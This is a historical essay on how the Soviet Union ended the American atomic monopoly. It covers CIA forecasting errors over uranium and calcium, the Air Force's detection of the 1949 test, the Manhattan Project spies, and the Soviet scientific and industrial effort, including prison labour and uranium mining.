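The best evidence on Soviet uranium refining came from eastern Germany. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from the former I. G. Farben works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, told the Western side in Berlin that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. During the war the Auergesellschaft company had used calcium to turn uranium oxide into metal for the German atomic programme. Nikolaus Riehl, who had led the company's research team, was now working for the Soviets with most of his old colleagues.

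By mid-January 1947 American intelligence had confirmed the report. The Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, distilled to remove impurities. American firms made only three to five tons a year for all non-atomic uses. German radio-tube makers had bought about five tons a month from Bitterfeld during the war, but they needed only 95 per cent purity, which didn't require distilling. Lowenhaupt's section could find no ordinary use for so much distilled calcium.

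The tonnage also indicated how much uranium the Soviets meant to refine. Freeing one atom of uranium takes two atoms of calcium, or about 80 tons of calcium for every 238 tons of uranium, so 30 tons of calcium could yield at most about 89 tons of metal. Allowing for losses, the working estimate was up to 60 tons a month. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* gives the same figure. At that rate, the Soviets would have used up all the uranium the CIA thought they had, in stock and in the ground, in less than four years.

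In June 1947 the analysts reported that the calcium appeared to be for two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, but that the estimated ore reserves could not support a project of that size. They accepted the geologists' estimate and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly.

The evidence kept improving. A source inside the works provided papers for three rail cars of calcium that left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where Riehl's team was making uranium metal. An American laboratory tested samples and found the calcium pure enough for a reactor. By 1948 a British agent at Bitterfeld was supplying monthly box-by-box lists of shipments.

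In the spring of 1948, British and American officers planned to sabotage the calcium with boron-10, which absorbs neutrons and would have spoiled the uranium. They obtained the boron, but Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium for a year, and the agent, afraid of being caught, refused to add as much as the plan needed. Intelligence officers were therefore confident enough of the calcium's destination to attempt a risky operation, while the official forecast was still based on the assumption that Soviet uranium was too scarce for a large programme.

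In mid-1949 the calcium and ore evidence still disagreed. The Soviet stock of distilled calcium, 680 tons, was enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the ore estimate allowed for only 850 tons, or 1,320 at most. The analysts compromised by assuming a single 250-megawatt reactor, moderated by either graphite or heavy water.

Intelligence analysts also misjudged which moderator the Soviets were more likely to use in their reactors. A State Department note on the joint estimate of 1 July 1949 reported definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme, but not even "low grade rumors" of graphite pure enough for a reactor. According to the note, the Soviets could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if they relied on heavy water alone. It also mentioned signs that they had finished a plant for extracting plutonium, but suggested that they might have built it before they had any plutonium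 to extract.

The reactor that made the plutonium for RDS-1 used graphite. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite for speed. The Soviet specifications for the calcium were a clue, because graphite reactors need much purer uranium than heavy-water reactors do, and the specifications were strict enough for graphite. Looking back, Lowenhaupt found it odd that nobody had concluded from them that the reactor used graphite.

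The calcium specifications were also a clue to the timing of the Soviet program. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld impurity limits that they had apparently taken straight from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with more realistic ones. The Americans guessed from the change that Soviet scientists had been experimenting with part of a reactor. They learned much later that the first complete Soviet reactor had started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946, at least six months earlier than the estimates assumed.

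Counting the American interval of 31½ months from the true date gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before RDS-1. Steury argues that American experience was not a valid timetable, because it left out what the Soviets gained from published information, spies, German scientists and the certainty that a bomb could work. Those advantages were real, and such a close match between two countries with such different resources must have been partly luck. But the analysts made larger errors by starting the count six to twelve months late and then adding three years for a shortage that caused less delay than that.

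### Hubris, neglect and geology

Lowenhaupt blamed "hubris". He and his colleagues had never seriously considered that their uranium figures might be too low and that the Soviets might be planning sensibly.

Steury also suggests that analysts trained as scientists may have been used to hard data and not known what to do with reports from secret sources. This fits the outcome, but the Bitterfeld evidence was unusually hard. It included laboratory analyses and shipping papers, and wartime aerial photographs of the works agreed with the source's production figures. The geological evidence was softer because it rested on so little prospecting, so if the analysts did prefer hard data, they misjudged which data were hard.

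The office may also have paid too little attention to atomic energy. None of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the subject, and from 1948 the Berlin crisis and the Italian elections took up much of its time. But the nuclear specialists wrote separate reports throughout this period, every six months by 1949, so it seems more likely that the neglect was among the people who received those reports and could have questioned them.

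Others blamed poor coordination. Months before the test, a committee reviewing the CIA had criticized its "lack of coordination" in scientific intelligence. Houghton adds that the government had broken up much of the wartime organization that had correctly judged the German bomb programme, and was slow to rebuild it because officials thought they had years to spare. Predicting a late Soviet bomb therefore weakened the case for the work that might have corrected the prediction. But coordination alone would not have been enough, since the six agencies on the committee that produced the joint estimate of July 1949 agreed on the wrong date.

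Willard Machle, the CIA's assistant director for scientific intelligence, gave the most specific diagnosis. On 29 September 1949 he complained to Hillenkoetter of "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence" in estimating the Soviet bomb, by which he meant estimates of Soviet uranium that rested "entirely on geologic reasoning". Machle had an interest in the matter, because the forecast of 24 August carried his office's serial number, but his account fits the record best. The analysts had collected, understood and recorded the contrary evidence, but they set it aside because of one estimate they did not question.

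### How the Air Force detected the test

The United States learned of RDS-1 by sampling the air. An atomic explosion leaves radioactive fission products that the wind can carry for thousands of miles, and aircraft can collect them on filter paper. In September 1947 General Eisenhower, the Army Chief of Staff, had made the air force responsible for detecting foreign explosions. By the spring of 1949 specially equipped weather planes were regularly flying over the North Pacific.

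On 3 September 1949 one of these planes flew from Japan to Alaska. Northrup and Rock, in a 1966 account for the CIA's internal journal, report that a filter exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet gave 85 counts a minute on a radiation counter. The threshold for an alert was 50. Until 1 August it had been 100, which this filter would not have reached, although a second one from the same flight gave 153. The system had produced 111 earlier alerts, all from natural causes. A chart from Friday's intelligence briefing, still in the analysis centre in Washington, gave 1951 as the earliest date for a Soviet test and 1953 as the most likely.

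Over the next two weeks aircrews made 92 special flights and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Fission products decay at different rates, so chemists could use their proportions to work out when the explosion had happened. They dated it to the last days of August and could also tell that it was a plutonium bomb.

The programme nearly lost its funding during those weeks. An advisory panel set up in the spring had just recommended cutting its budget, and the board that controlled military research ordered a stop to spending on it. The board's chairman reversed the order after the Air Force told him what it had found.

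Hillenkoetter gave Truman a first report on 9 September. According to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, his leading hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance*, which had an extremely limited circulation, also mentioned a volcano in northern Japan, gases from the Hanford plant, and waste or an accident at a Soviet atomic plant.

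On 20 September a panel under Vannevar Bush told the Air Force that the evidence was consistent with an atomic bomb. On the same day, as Burr points out, the CIA's estimates office issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Few people had seen the report to Truman, so the estimates office may not have known about the samples. Truman announced the Soviet explosion three days later.

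In October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee, "I don't think we were taken by surprise", and said the estimate was off by a few months. The chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the CIA's forecast of mid-1953. Hillenkoetter was measuring from the agency's earliest date, and McMahon from its most probable one.

### Scoring the forecasts

Dividing the predicted interval by the actual one is a simple way to compare forecasts made at different times. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exact. A higher ratio means the bomb came sooner than predicted, and a lower ratio means it came later.

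In July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953, 60 months away, as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviets tested one after 14 months, so the forecast was about 4.3 times the actual wait. In November 1945 Groves predicted 15 to 20 years for a programme run in complete secrecy. The test came 3.75 years later, so his forecast was 4 to 5.3 times the actual wait.

The table gives the same calculation for the main forecasts of both schools and for the official estimates. The time for the Franck committee's forecast starts at Hiroshima, because the committee was predicting the time from the first demonstration of the bomb.

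| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Months predicted | Months that passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 36–48 | 59 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | 36–48 | 49 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Groves, any level of effort | October 1945 | 60–240 | 47 | 1.3–5.1 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | 72 | 46 | 1.6 |
| Groves, complete secrecy | November 1945 | 180–240 | 45 | 4.0–5.3 |
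| Vandenberg | December 1945 | 24 | 45 | 0.5 |
| Langmuir | spring 1946 | 36 | about 41 | 0.9 |
| Bethe and Seitz | spring 1946 | 60 | about 41 | 1.5 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 38–86 | 34 | 1.1–2.5 |
| CIA, "doubtful" before 1953 | December 1947 | 60 or more | 20 | 3.0 or more |
| Compton | May 1948 | 48 or more | 16 | 3.0 or more |
| CIA, earliest date | July 1948 | 24 | 14 | 1.7 |
| CIA, most probable date | July 1948 | 60 | 14 | 4.3 |
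| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | 29 | 13 | 2.2 |
| Laurence | November 1948 | 48 | 10 | 4.8 |

Apart from Groves, most forecasters from 1944 to 1946 were within a factor of two. From December 1947, every forecast except the CIA's earliest date overestimated the remaining time by more than a factor of two, because forecasters kept predicting four or five years as the actual time left shrank. In July 1948, an official with no secret information who relied on Bethe and Seitz's earlier prediction of 1951 would have scored about 2.3, close to the British committee's score and much better than the CIA's.

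The ratio heavily penalizes forecasts made shortly before the event. When the CIA repeated its forecast on 24 August 1949, it was predicting a wait of 46 months. The wait was five days, so the ratio was about 280, even though the predicted date was no more wrong than it had been in July 1948. The CIA's July 1948 forecast and Groves's have nearly the same ratio, but the CIA missed the date by just under four years and Groves by 11 to 16. The table also mixes milestones, since the CIA's 1946 forecast was for a bomb at the production stage.

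We also can't tell from the table which forecasters were good. To check whether someone is well calibrated, we would need many of their forecasts, so we could see whether events they gave a 70 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time, and the table covers only one event. A forecaster who put the chance of a test by August 1949 at one in ten might have been reasoning well, and Langmuir may have been lucky.

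A single event counts heavily against a forecaster who had nearly ruled it out. In December 1947 the CIA was "almost certain" that there would be no Soviet bomb before 1951. If that meant a 95 per cent chance, the agency gave at most a 5 per cent chance to a Soviet bomb before 1951, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

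## The view that spies ended the monopoly

Early in 1950 the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed that he had spied for the Soviet Union while working on the bomb at Los Alamos. After that, the popular view was that espionage had let the Soviets build their bomb much sooner.

John Earl Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, argues for this view in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview* (2017). He accepts that Soviet physicists understood the theory of the bomb as well as anyone, but says they lacked experience of putting it into practice. The Americans had tried several ways of separating uranium and making plutonium, and had found out at great expense which ones worked. Haynes argues that spies let the Soviets skip the methods that didn't work and build a bomb with a fraction of the money, time and manpower. He thinks they would have succeeded eventually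 without spies, but much later.

### What the spies passed, and when

The first important document came from Britain, where the MAUD committee, a group of physicists advising the government, reported in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was possible and could be ready in time for the war. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent, was private secretary to Lord Hankey, the minister who supervised the work. Ord writes that Cairncross sent the Soviets a summary of the report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists received the same findings. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, an informant in the British civil service also told the Soviets within days that Britain had decided to begin work.

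In March 1943 the Soviets learned that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium suitable for a bomb. Ord thinks this information probably came from Fuchs, a German Communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis and joined the British programme in May 1941. American scientists had published a clue in their article on the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. Soviet scientists noticed the article only three years later, after intelligence had drawn their attention to plutonium.

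The Soviets eventually took the plutonium route, and enriching uranium instead would have been slow. The historian David Holloway, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), says that their separation plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. But the Smyth Report made the plutonium route public in August 1945, and until then the Soviets had too little uranium to build a reactor anyway, so the spies' early news of this route helped them less than its date suggests.

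The information from Los Alamos was harder to replace. Fuchs moved to New York in late 1943 and to Los Alamos in August 1944, where he worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb. Soviet intelligence lost touch with him for several months after the second move because he had no contact in New Mexico and his handlers did not know where he was. They found him again when he visited his sister.

Fuchs then told the Soviets about the spontaneous fission that rules out a gun-type plutonium bomb. Holloway says this was completely new to them, because they had no plutonium samples to measure. Without Fuchs, they would probably have found out only after their first reactor, which started in December 1946, had made enough plutonium to test. They might have spent the time until then designing a gun-type bomb that could not work. Fuchs also described the implosion bomb to them in detail, and Ord dates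 Fuchs's fullest account to October 1945.

Theodore Hall, a physicist who had graduated from Harvard at 18, separately described the same bomb. He approached the Soviets while on leave in New York in the autumn of 1944, aged 19. According to notes later made from the KGB's files, he wanted to keep countries that had the weapon from blackmailing the Soviet Union at a peace conference. His stated purpose was thus to prevent a monopoly on the bomb, which no country had yet built. Ord dates Hall's description of the implosion bomb to October 1944, but also says the Soviets first received information about implosion in March 1945, so Hall probably passed on the details in 1945.

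Several other people passed information about particular parts of the project. The table draws on Ord, on Haynes, and on Klehr and Haynes's *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019).

| Spy | Position | What he passed |
|---|---|---|
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Information on the explosive lenses, and a sample of part of the trigger |
| George Koval | Radiation safety officer at Oak Ridge and at a plant in Ohio | Details of the component that starts the chain reaction |
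| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | Documents, and tiny samples of two kinds of uranium |
| Russell McNutt | Engineer at Kellex, the firm that designed the gas diffusion plant at Oak Ridge | Plant designs |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Oak Ridge, then Los Alamos | Unknown |

Klehr and Haynes used FBI files declassified long after the war to identify Seborer as a spy. In 1955 his go-between, a New York lawyer, wrote on a slip of paper that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", and then burned the paper. But in 1947 KGB headquarters had described Seborer's group as hardly used. Klehr and Haynes suggest he may have supplied more to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, before the KGB took over the group in 1945. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The story of Oscar Seborer* still ranks Fuchs as by far the most damaging spy there.

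The famous spy "Perseus" probably never existed. Ord describes him as an unidentified physicist who passed on summaries of 237 secret papers in the spring of 1943. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Soviet and Russian intelligence officers invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not yet been publicly exposed. Hall had not joined the project by the spring of 1943, so if the Soviets did receive those summaries then, someone else sent them.

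One Soviet estimate put the total intelligence received at about 10,000 typewritten pages. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, reproduce a letter of 29 September 1944 in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, mentions spending a month on 3,000 pages of new material. Hall had not yet volunteered to spy, and Fuchs had only just reached Los Alamos and was out of contact with Soviet intelligence. Most of those pages must therefore have come from Britain and from other American sites, and much of the intelligence probably concerned reactors and factories rather than the weapon.

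Historians know about the spies mostly from KGB cables that American codebreakers deciphered, notes on KGB files, and confessions and trials. Far less has come out of the GRU's archives, and some code names in the cables have still not been matched to real people, so the list of spies may be incomplete.

### How Kurchatov used the material

In the autumn of 1942 Kurchatov first saw the intelligence, which included a Russian translation of the MAUD report. He judged that good physicists had written the report and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought. On 27 November he sent his analysis to Vyacheslav Molotov, who then oversaw the work, and proposed a special government committee to run the project.

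Kurchatov also used the intelligence to argue for resources. In the letter of September 1944, he pleaded for more support from Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, contrasting the enormous effort abroad with the "completely unsatisfactory" state of his own programme. Molotov was still in charge of the programme then, and Beria took over that December. Intelligence about the scale of the American project could help a scientist get money and staff even when it included nothing he could use in the laboratory.

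Kurchatov could show the documents to very few people. He shared some with Yulii Khariton, who later ran the weapons laboratory, and with permission he could show deputies the parts that concerned their work. Most of the scientists did not know where his information came from, and some assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. He could steer a colleague towards a promising method, or away from a bad one, without saying how he knew, and he gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

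Soviet secrecy about the intelligence made it somewhat less useful, since scientists who had not seen an American result had to work it out again. But it also gave Kurchatov an independent way to check what the spies sent. If a colleague who knew nothing of the intelligence reached the same answer, the stolen figure was probably right.

Such checks were necessary because Beria feared a trap. He had distrusted Cairncross and the other agents recruited at Cambridge, partly because their reports seemed too good. He did not fully trust his own scientists either. Holloway recounts that after RDS-1 exploded, Beria asked a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 whether this one had looked the same.

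Having two sources for the design therefore mattered a great deal. If Kurchatov had thought each source had a one in ten chance of passing a false design, the chance that two independent sources were both doing so would have been one in a hundred. Fuchs and Hall were not completely independent, because they worked in the same laboratory and the Americans could in principle have misled both. Greenglass made that less likely, because he worked with the parts rather than the theory. Haynes calls the combination of a senior scientist, a junior scientist and a machinist ideal for Soviet intelligence.

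### Why the Soviets copied the American bomb

Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had chosen the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. Stalin also wanted to follow the American path closely because he believed it was the fastest and most reliable. Holloway points out that RDS-1 was probably not an exact copy, because reproducing every part exactly would have cost more than adapting the design to what Soviet factories could make.

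The scientists also had personal reasons to prefer a design that had already worked. They later told a story that Beria drew up a list of punishments in case the test failed, with execution for some and prison for others, and that he used the same list to hand out honours after the test succeeded. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but thinks the story reflects how the scientists saw their position. For people in that position, a better bomb of their own was not worth even a small extra risk of failure.

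The choice also depended on what the Soviets could produce. Holloway thinks their first bomb would have been the simpler gun type if they had had highly enriched uranium in time. Because they had trouble enriching uranium, they depended on plutonium and therefore needed implosion. This made the spies' information more valuable, because implosion was the hardest part of the weapon to invent and the part Fuchs and Hall knew most about.

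### Did checking take as long as inventing?

Gordin considers it an open question whether the stolen information saved the Soviets any time, because they checked it repeatedly and had to adapt it to their own conditions. He grants that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty.

However, checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. A designer who starts with a working bomb design avoids months of work on designs that fail, and a physicist with a stolen measurement knows what to measure and roughly what result to expect. Gordin is right only if the checking was so thorough that it amounted to doing the work again. This did happen where Kurchatov's colleagues repeated calculations without knowing that he had the answers. But he still knew which questions to give them, and choosing the questions is often the harder part of research. It seems more likely than not that the spies saved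 some time.

Even if the spies saved no time on average, making the completion date more predictable would have been useful. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a programme without spies had an even chance of finishing the weapon in two years or in four, while one that carefully checked a stolen design would take exactly three. Both average three years, but the second has no risk of taking four, so Stalin could plan around it with much more confidence. Gordin can therefore doubt that espionage saved time and still think it was useful.

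Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory and is named after him, give the physicists more of the credit. They argue that the intelligence prevented mistakes and, by their estimate, saved about a year, but that it would have been useless without Soviet calculations to confirm it. The institute and historians of espionage each have an obvious stake in their own account, but the two accounts are largely compatible. Haynes agrees that the Soviets had excellent physicists, and a country without them could have done little with 10,000 pages of American research.

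Haynes's claim about blind alleys is harder to defend. In 1943 Kurchatov's laboratory was already working on reactors moderated by ordinary water, graphite and heavy water, and on more than one way of separating uranium. Holloway says that after Hiroshima the Soviets, like the Americans, pursued every path. The Soviet programme does not seem to have needed only a fraction of the American manpower either. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, against about 125,000 at the peak of the Manhattan Project. About half of the 600,000 were prospecting for uranium or mining it, whereas the Americans could buy much of theirs from the Congo, so the comparison is not quite fair. But it suggests that espionage saved more on research than on industry, which accounted for most of the cost.

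The spies may have brought the Soviet test forward by less time than they saved on the bomb's design, because the test also depended on the supply of plutonium. The Soviets had a detailed description of the bomb by October 1945, almost four years before they exploded one. Kurchatov's first target was 1947, but the date slipped as the programme ran into trouble making plutonium. Holloway says that problems with the first production reactor shut it down for a year. If the designers were waiting for plutonium, the stolen design brought the test forward only by however long they would otherwise have kept working after the plutonium was ready. They might well have needed that extra time, since without the spies they would probably not have known before 1947 that they needed implosion.

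The later work on the hydrogen bomb allows a rough comparison between Soviet scientists who received intelligence from spies and those who did not. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for such a weapon, and the Soviet government set up two groups to study it. The group under the physicist Yakov Zeldovich received the intelligence. The other group, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not, and the Soviets tested Sakharov's design first, in August 1953. This shows that Soviet physicists could invent a weapon without stolen plans. It is weaker evidence about RDS-1, because the American hydrogen bomb design that Fuchs described turned out not to work, while the implosion bomb he described had already destroyed Nagasaki.

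### The reports that went unread

The Soviets also wasted much of their early advantage. The MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it for about a year, partly because Beria distrusted the source. German armies were also advancing on the city, and a weapon that might be ready in two or three years could not help stop them. The United States neglected the British findings at first too, but began acting on them within months, while the Soviet Union did not authorize even a small research project until 28 September 1942.

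The project stayed small for the rest of the war. In May 1945, when they had thousands of pages of intelligence, Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin for only about 400 more people for the laboratory, including support staff. Holloway describes their proposal as still essentially laboratory work. Stalin made the bomb his highest priority only after Hiroshima, in a decree of 20 August 1945.

This weakens the claim that early warning gave the Soviets a long head start, because they did relatively little with it for four years. It does not count against the later material in the same way, because the fullest description of the bomb arrived just as Stalin was providing the people and money to build it. Holloway has also argued that espionage would have mattered even more if Soviet leaders had taken the wartime reports seriously, which implies that their distrust did more than American security to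 preserve the American lead.

### Why security failed

Groves ran an elaborate security system, with censored mail and monitored telephones. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that it did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. Groves later told Congress that the system's main purpose had been to prevent leaks and indiscretions, not to find disloyal employees. He had also worried that if Congress discovered how much the project was spending, it might cut off the money or investigate the project's leaders after the war. The system worked well at keeping the project secret from outsiders. Few members of Congress knew about the project, and there is no known case of a successful German spy in it.

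Haynes ranks the Soviet Union fourth among the targets of American counter-intelligence, after Germany, Japan and Italy. It was a lower priority because it was an ally. The United States was openly sending the Soviets industrial information along with war supplies. It also granted their request for a kilogram of purified uranium, though it deliberately sent impure metal. Soviet officers called the stolen material "Super Lend-Lease", after the American aid programme, and flew it out from the airfield that programme used.

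Army counter-intelligence and the FBI split responsibility for catching spies, and they did not get on. The Army did not tell the FBI about the Manhattan Project, and the FBI took a couple of years to find out. Both were following Martin Kamen, a Berkeley chemist, without knowing about each other. Haynes says their agents ran into one another at the door of a restaurant where Kamen was meeting a Soviet intelligence officer.

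The agencies did stop some people. Kamen lost his job after that lunch, although he later said he had discussed only nuclear medicine. The FBI overheard Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, offering information to a Communist organizer whose house it had bugged, and he too had to leave the project. When the FBI saw the chemist Clarence Hiskey with a GRU officer, the Army called him up for military service and posted him to rural Canada. In each case, the agencies were already watching either the scientist or the person he met. Fuchs and Hall got through because nobody was watching them or their couriers.

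Communism attracted many educated people in the 1930s, and vetting strict enough to exclude everyone with left-wing sympathies would have deprived the project of some of its best scientists, most of whom were not spies. Groves accepted the risk of employing spies to finish the bomb during the war. The FBI moved its main effort from German to Soviet espionage only in 1945. Late that year, after Fuchs had already described the bomb to the Soviets, a KGB courier named Elizabeth Bentley defected and revealed how many sources the KGB had in the American government.

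## The view that Soviet science and industry ended it

When Soviet secrecy ended in the early 1990s, retired intelligence officers claimed that they and their agents, not the physicists, deserved the credit for the Soviet bomb. Yulii Khariton, who had directed the weapons laboratory's scientific work since 1946, and Yuri Smirnov rejected this claim outright in *The Khariton version* (1993). *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993) describes a lecture in which they pointed to Soviet nuclear physicists' work before 1941.

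Neither man denied the spying. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, quotes Khariton telling the army newspaper in August 1992 that the first bomb "was a replica of the American". Both men argued that a stolen description is useless to a country without scientists who can understand it and factories that can make what it describes. Shamberg, an economist who spent most of his career in the Soviet Union, adds that a planned economy could concentrate people and materials on a single goal, whatever this did to the rest of the country.

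### Physics before the war

Most of the project's leading scientists came from Leningrad. Abram Ioffe, who headed the Physical-Technical Institute there, set up a department of nuclear physics in December 1932, when most people thought the subject had no practical use. Igor Kurchatov took charge of it about six months later. Nikolai Semenov ran a related institute, where he studied chemical chain reactions, work that later won him a Nobel Prize. In these reactions, as in fission, one event can set off several more. So when fission was discovered, his pupils Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich already knew the kind of mathematics they needed.

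Several of these physicists had also trained abroad. Khariton took his doctorate at Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford, and Pyotr Kapitsa worked there for more than a decade. In 1932 a group in Kharkov split lithium nuclei with accelerated hydrogen, repeating an experiment done at Cambridge earlier that year.

Leningrad's Radium Institute built Europe's first cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles along a spiral path. Shamberg writes that its researchers used it to produce an intense beam of protons in the spring of 1937. David Holloway, quoted in a 1995 New York Review of Books review of his history of the project, says that the machine went into normal operation only at the end of 1940. Both dates can be right, but a cyclotron that took more than three years to become reliable is weaker evidence of Soviet strength than Shamberg suggests.

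Zeldovich and Khariton did the most important theoretical work. In papers from 1939 and 1940 they calculated the conditions for a chain reaction in uranium. They explained how heavy water or carbon could slow the neutrons, and showed that a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235 would make a sustained reaction possible. In the summer of 1939 they also spoke at a Leningrad seminar about the conditions for a nuclear explosion.

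In a 1941 paper that the German invasion kept out of print, they estimated the critical mass for a bomb at 10 kilograms. According to Holloway's interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, they relied on a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German physicist working in Britain. Britain's MAUD committee also used Peierls's formulae, and in July 1941 it calculated about 9 kilograms. Both figures were far below the accepted value, which *Rudolf Peierls’ 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication* gives as about 45 kilograms. It attributes the British error to optimistic assumptions about the properties of uranium. But both groups had found that a bomb would take kilograms of uranium-235, not tons, which the German physicists never clearly established. The war also delayed the second half of the pair's article on fission, which appeared more than forty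 years late as *The mechanism of nuclear fission (Part II)* (1983).

In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, so Soviet physicists already knew about spontaneous fission when Klaus Fuchs warned them how common it was in reactor plutonium.

The case for prewar science has limits. The New York Review of Books describes Soviet nuclear physics as "not very strong". Soviet researchers struggled to keep up with Western results, which arrived late, and from 1937 the police arrested many promising scientists. Shamberg, who thinks much more highly of this work, concedes that most Soviet experts expected practical atomic energy to take at least 15 to 20 years. In 1940 three scientists in Kharkov sent the defence commissariat a design for a uranium bomb, but Khariton later concluded that the design had nothing to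 do with a real bomb.

Andranik Petrosyants, a veteran of the project, claimed in 1995 that without the German invasion the Soviet army could have had nuclear weapons within a couple of years. Shamberg attributes the claim to patriotism, since there was no uranium, no industry to process it and no government decision to build a weapon. Högselius and Klüppelberg argue in *Bomb geographies* that secret reports of British and American work made the Kremlin more interested in the expertise its scientists had built up over two decades. The Soviet Union therefore had people who could build a bomb by 1941, but they were put to work on one only because of news from abroad.

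### From a laboratory to an industry

Kurchatov's laboratory in Moscow had only 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists. That September it started up a cyclotron built with parts that Ioffe's institute had kept in its basements during the siege of Leningrad. The scientists used it to make their first micrograms of plutonium, about a billionth of what a bomb needed.

Stalin's crash programme began with the decree of 20 August 1945, which created a Special Committee of nine people under Lavrentiy Beria, including the head of state planning and two scientists, Kurchatov and Kapitsa. Every ministry had to obey the committee's orders. The decree also set up the First Chief Directorate to run the mines, plants and institutes, and barred other departments from asking about its work without special permission. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare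 no expense.

The directorate's head, Boris Vannikov, had run the munitions industry during the war. Shamberg considers this experience an important part of the explanation, because Western experts saw the war's damage to Soviet industry but overlooked what the war had added to it. The government had moved more than a thousand arms plants east, out of the Germans' reach, and by 1943 about 1,300 enterprises were making munitions. Vannikov could take over their managers, designers and workshops. The DuPont engineer who had disparaged Soviet workers to Groves knew them only from a civilian plant.

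Scientists did not control this industry. In November 1945 Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria and his colleagues on the committee behaved like "super-humans" and treated scientists as assistants. He wrote that Beria was a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. Kapitsa left the committee the next month and lost his institute in 1946. But Khariton and Smirnov, in a passage that Shamberg quotes, call Beria a first-class manager who gave the work the scale and pace it needed. They also described the police chief as the embodiment of evil, so they had little reason to flatter him.

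Holloway uses official figures to break down the workforce of more than 600,000 in 1951:

- 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany.
- More than 100,000 prospected for uranium or mined it in the Soviet Union.
- More than 200,000 worked in construction.
- About 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment and plutonium plants, and related facilities.

These figures date from two years after RDS-1, so they overstate the effort behind the first bomb. But in 1950 the CIA estimated that the programme already employed up to 460,000 people, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995).

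Many of these workers were prisoners. About 45,000 people built the plutonium complex in the Urals in 1947 and 1948, and Shamberg says most of them came from the camps. Another 7,000 prisoners worked on the enrichment plant near Sverdlovsk, where at first they had almost no machinery. Each day a prisoner there reached 151 per cent of the quota counted as three days of the sentence. Holloway found that very few of the prisoners who mined uranium went free even after completing their sentences. According to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, Khariton acknowledged in 1993 that prisoners had built the town around his laboratory, and indicated that this did not trouble him.

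### Where the uranium came from

Holloway regards the search for uranium as the main difference between the Soviet programme and the Manhattan Project. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its supply would come from. It had ordered mining to begin in November 1942, with a target of only four tons of uranium salts a year. In April 1945 the mines in Central Asia employed 565 people, including builders. Donkeys and camels carried the ore down mountain paths. Kurchatov needed about 50 tons of very pure uranium for his first reactor. The first ingot, delivered in December 1944, weighed a little over a kilogram.

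A find in Germany solved this immediate problem. In May 1945 Khariton and the physicist Isaak Kikoin went there with a Soviet search party and traced about 100 tons of uranium oxide to the town of Neustadt. Groves's men had already taken most of Germany's uranium. Uranium makes up about 85 per cent of the oxide's weight, so the find contained nearly twice the 45 tons of uranium the reactor eventually used.

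Khariton said Kurchatov estimated that the oxide saved a year on the first reactor. The claim is second-hand but believable, since Eastern Europe supplied only 60 tons in all of 1946. The oxide may not have saved a year on the bomb, though, because engineers began designing the production reactor in March 1946, nine months before the experimental one started running.

In 1946 the Soviets found large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains between Saxony and Czechoslovakia. The German side lay in the Soviet occupation zone. The Soviets also made agreements to get ore from Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland. Shamberg's figures, in tons of uranium contained in ore or concentrate, show that supply grew quickly and that little of it came from Soviet territory.

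| Year | Soviet Central Asia | Eastern Europe | Share from Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | no figure | 60 | – |
| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 76% |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 | 77% |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 | 83% |
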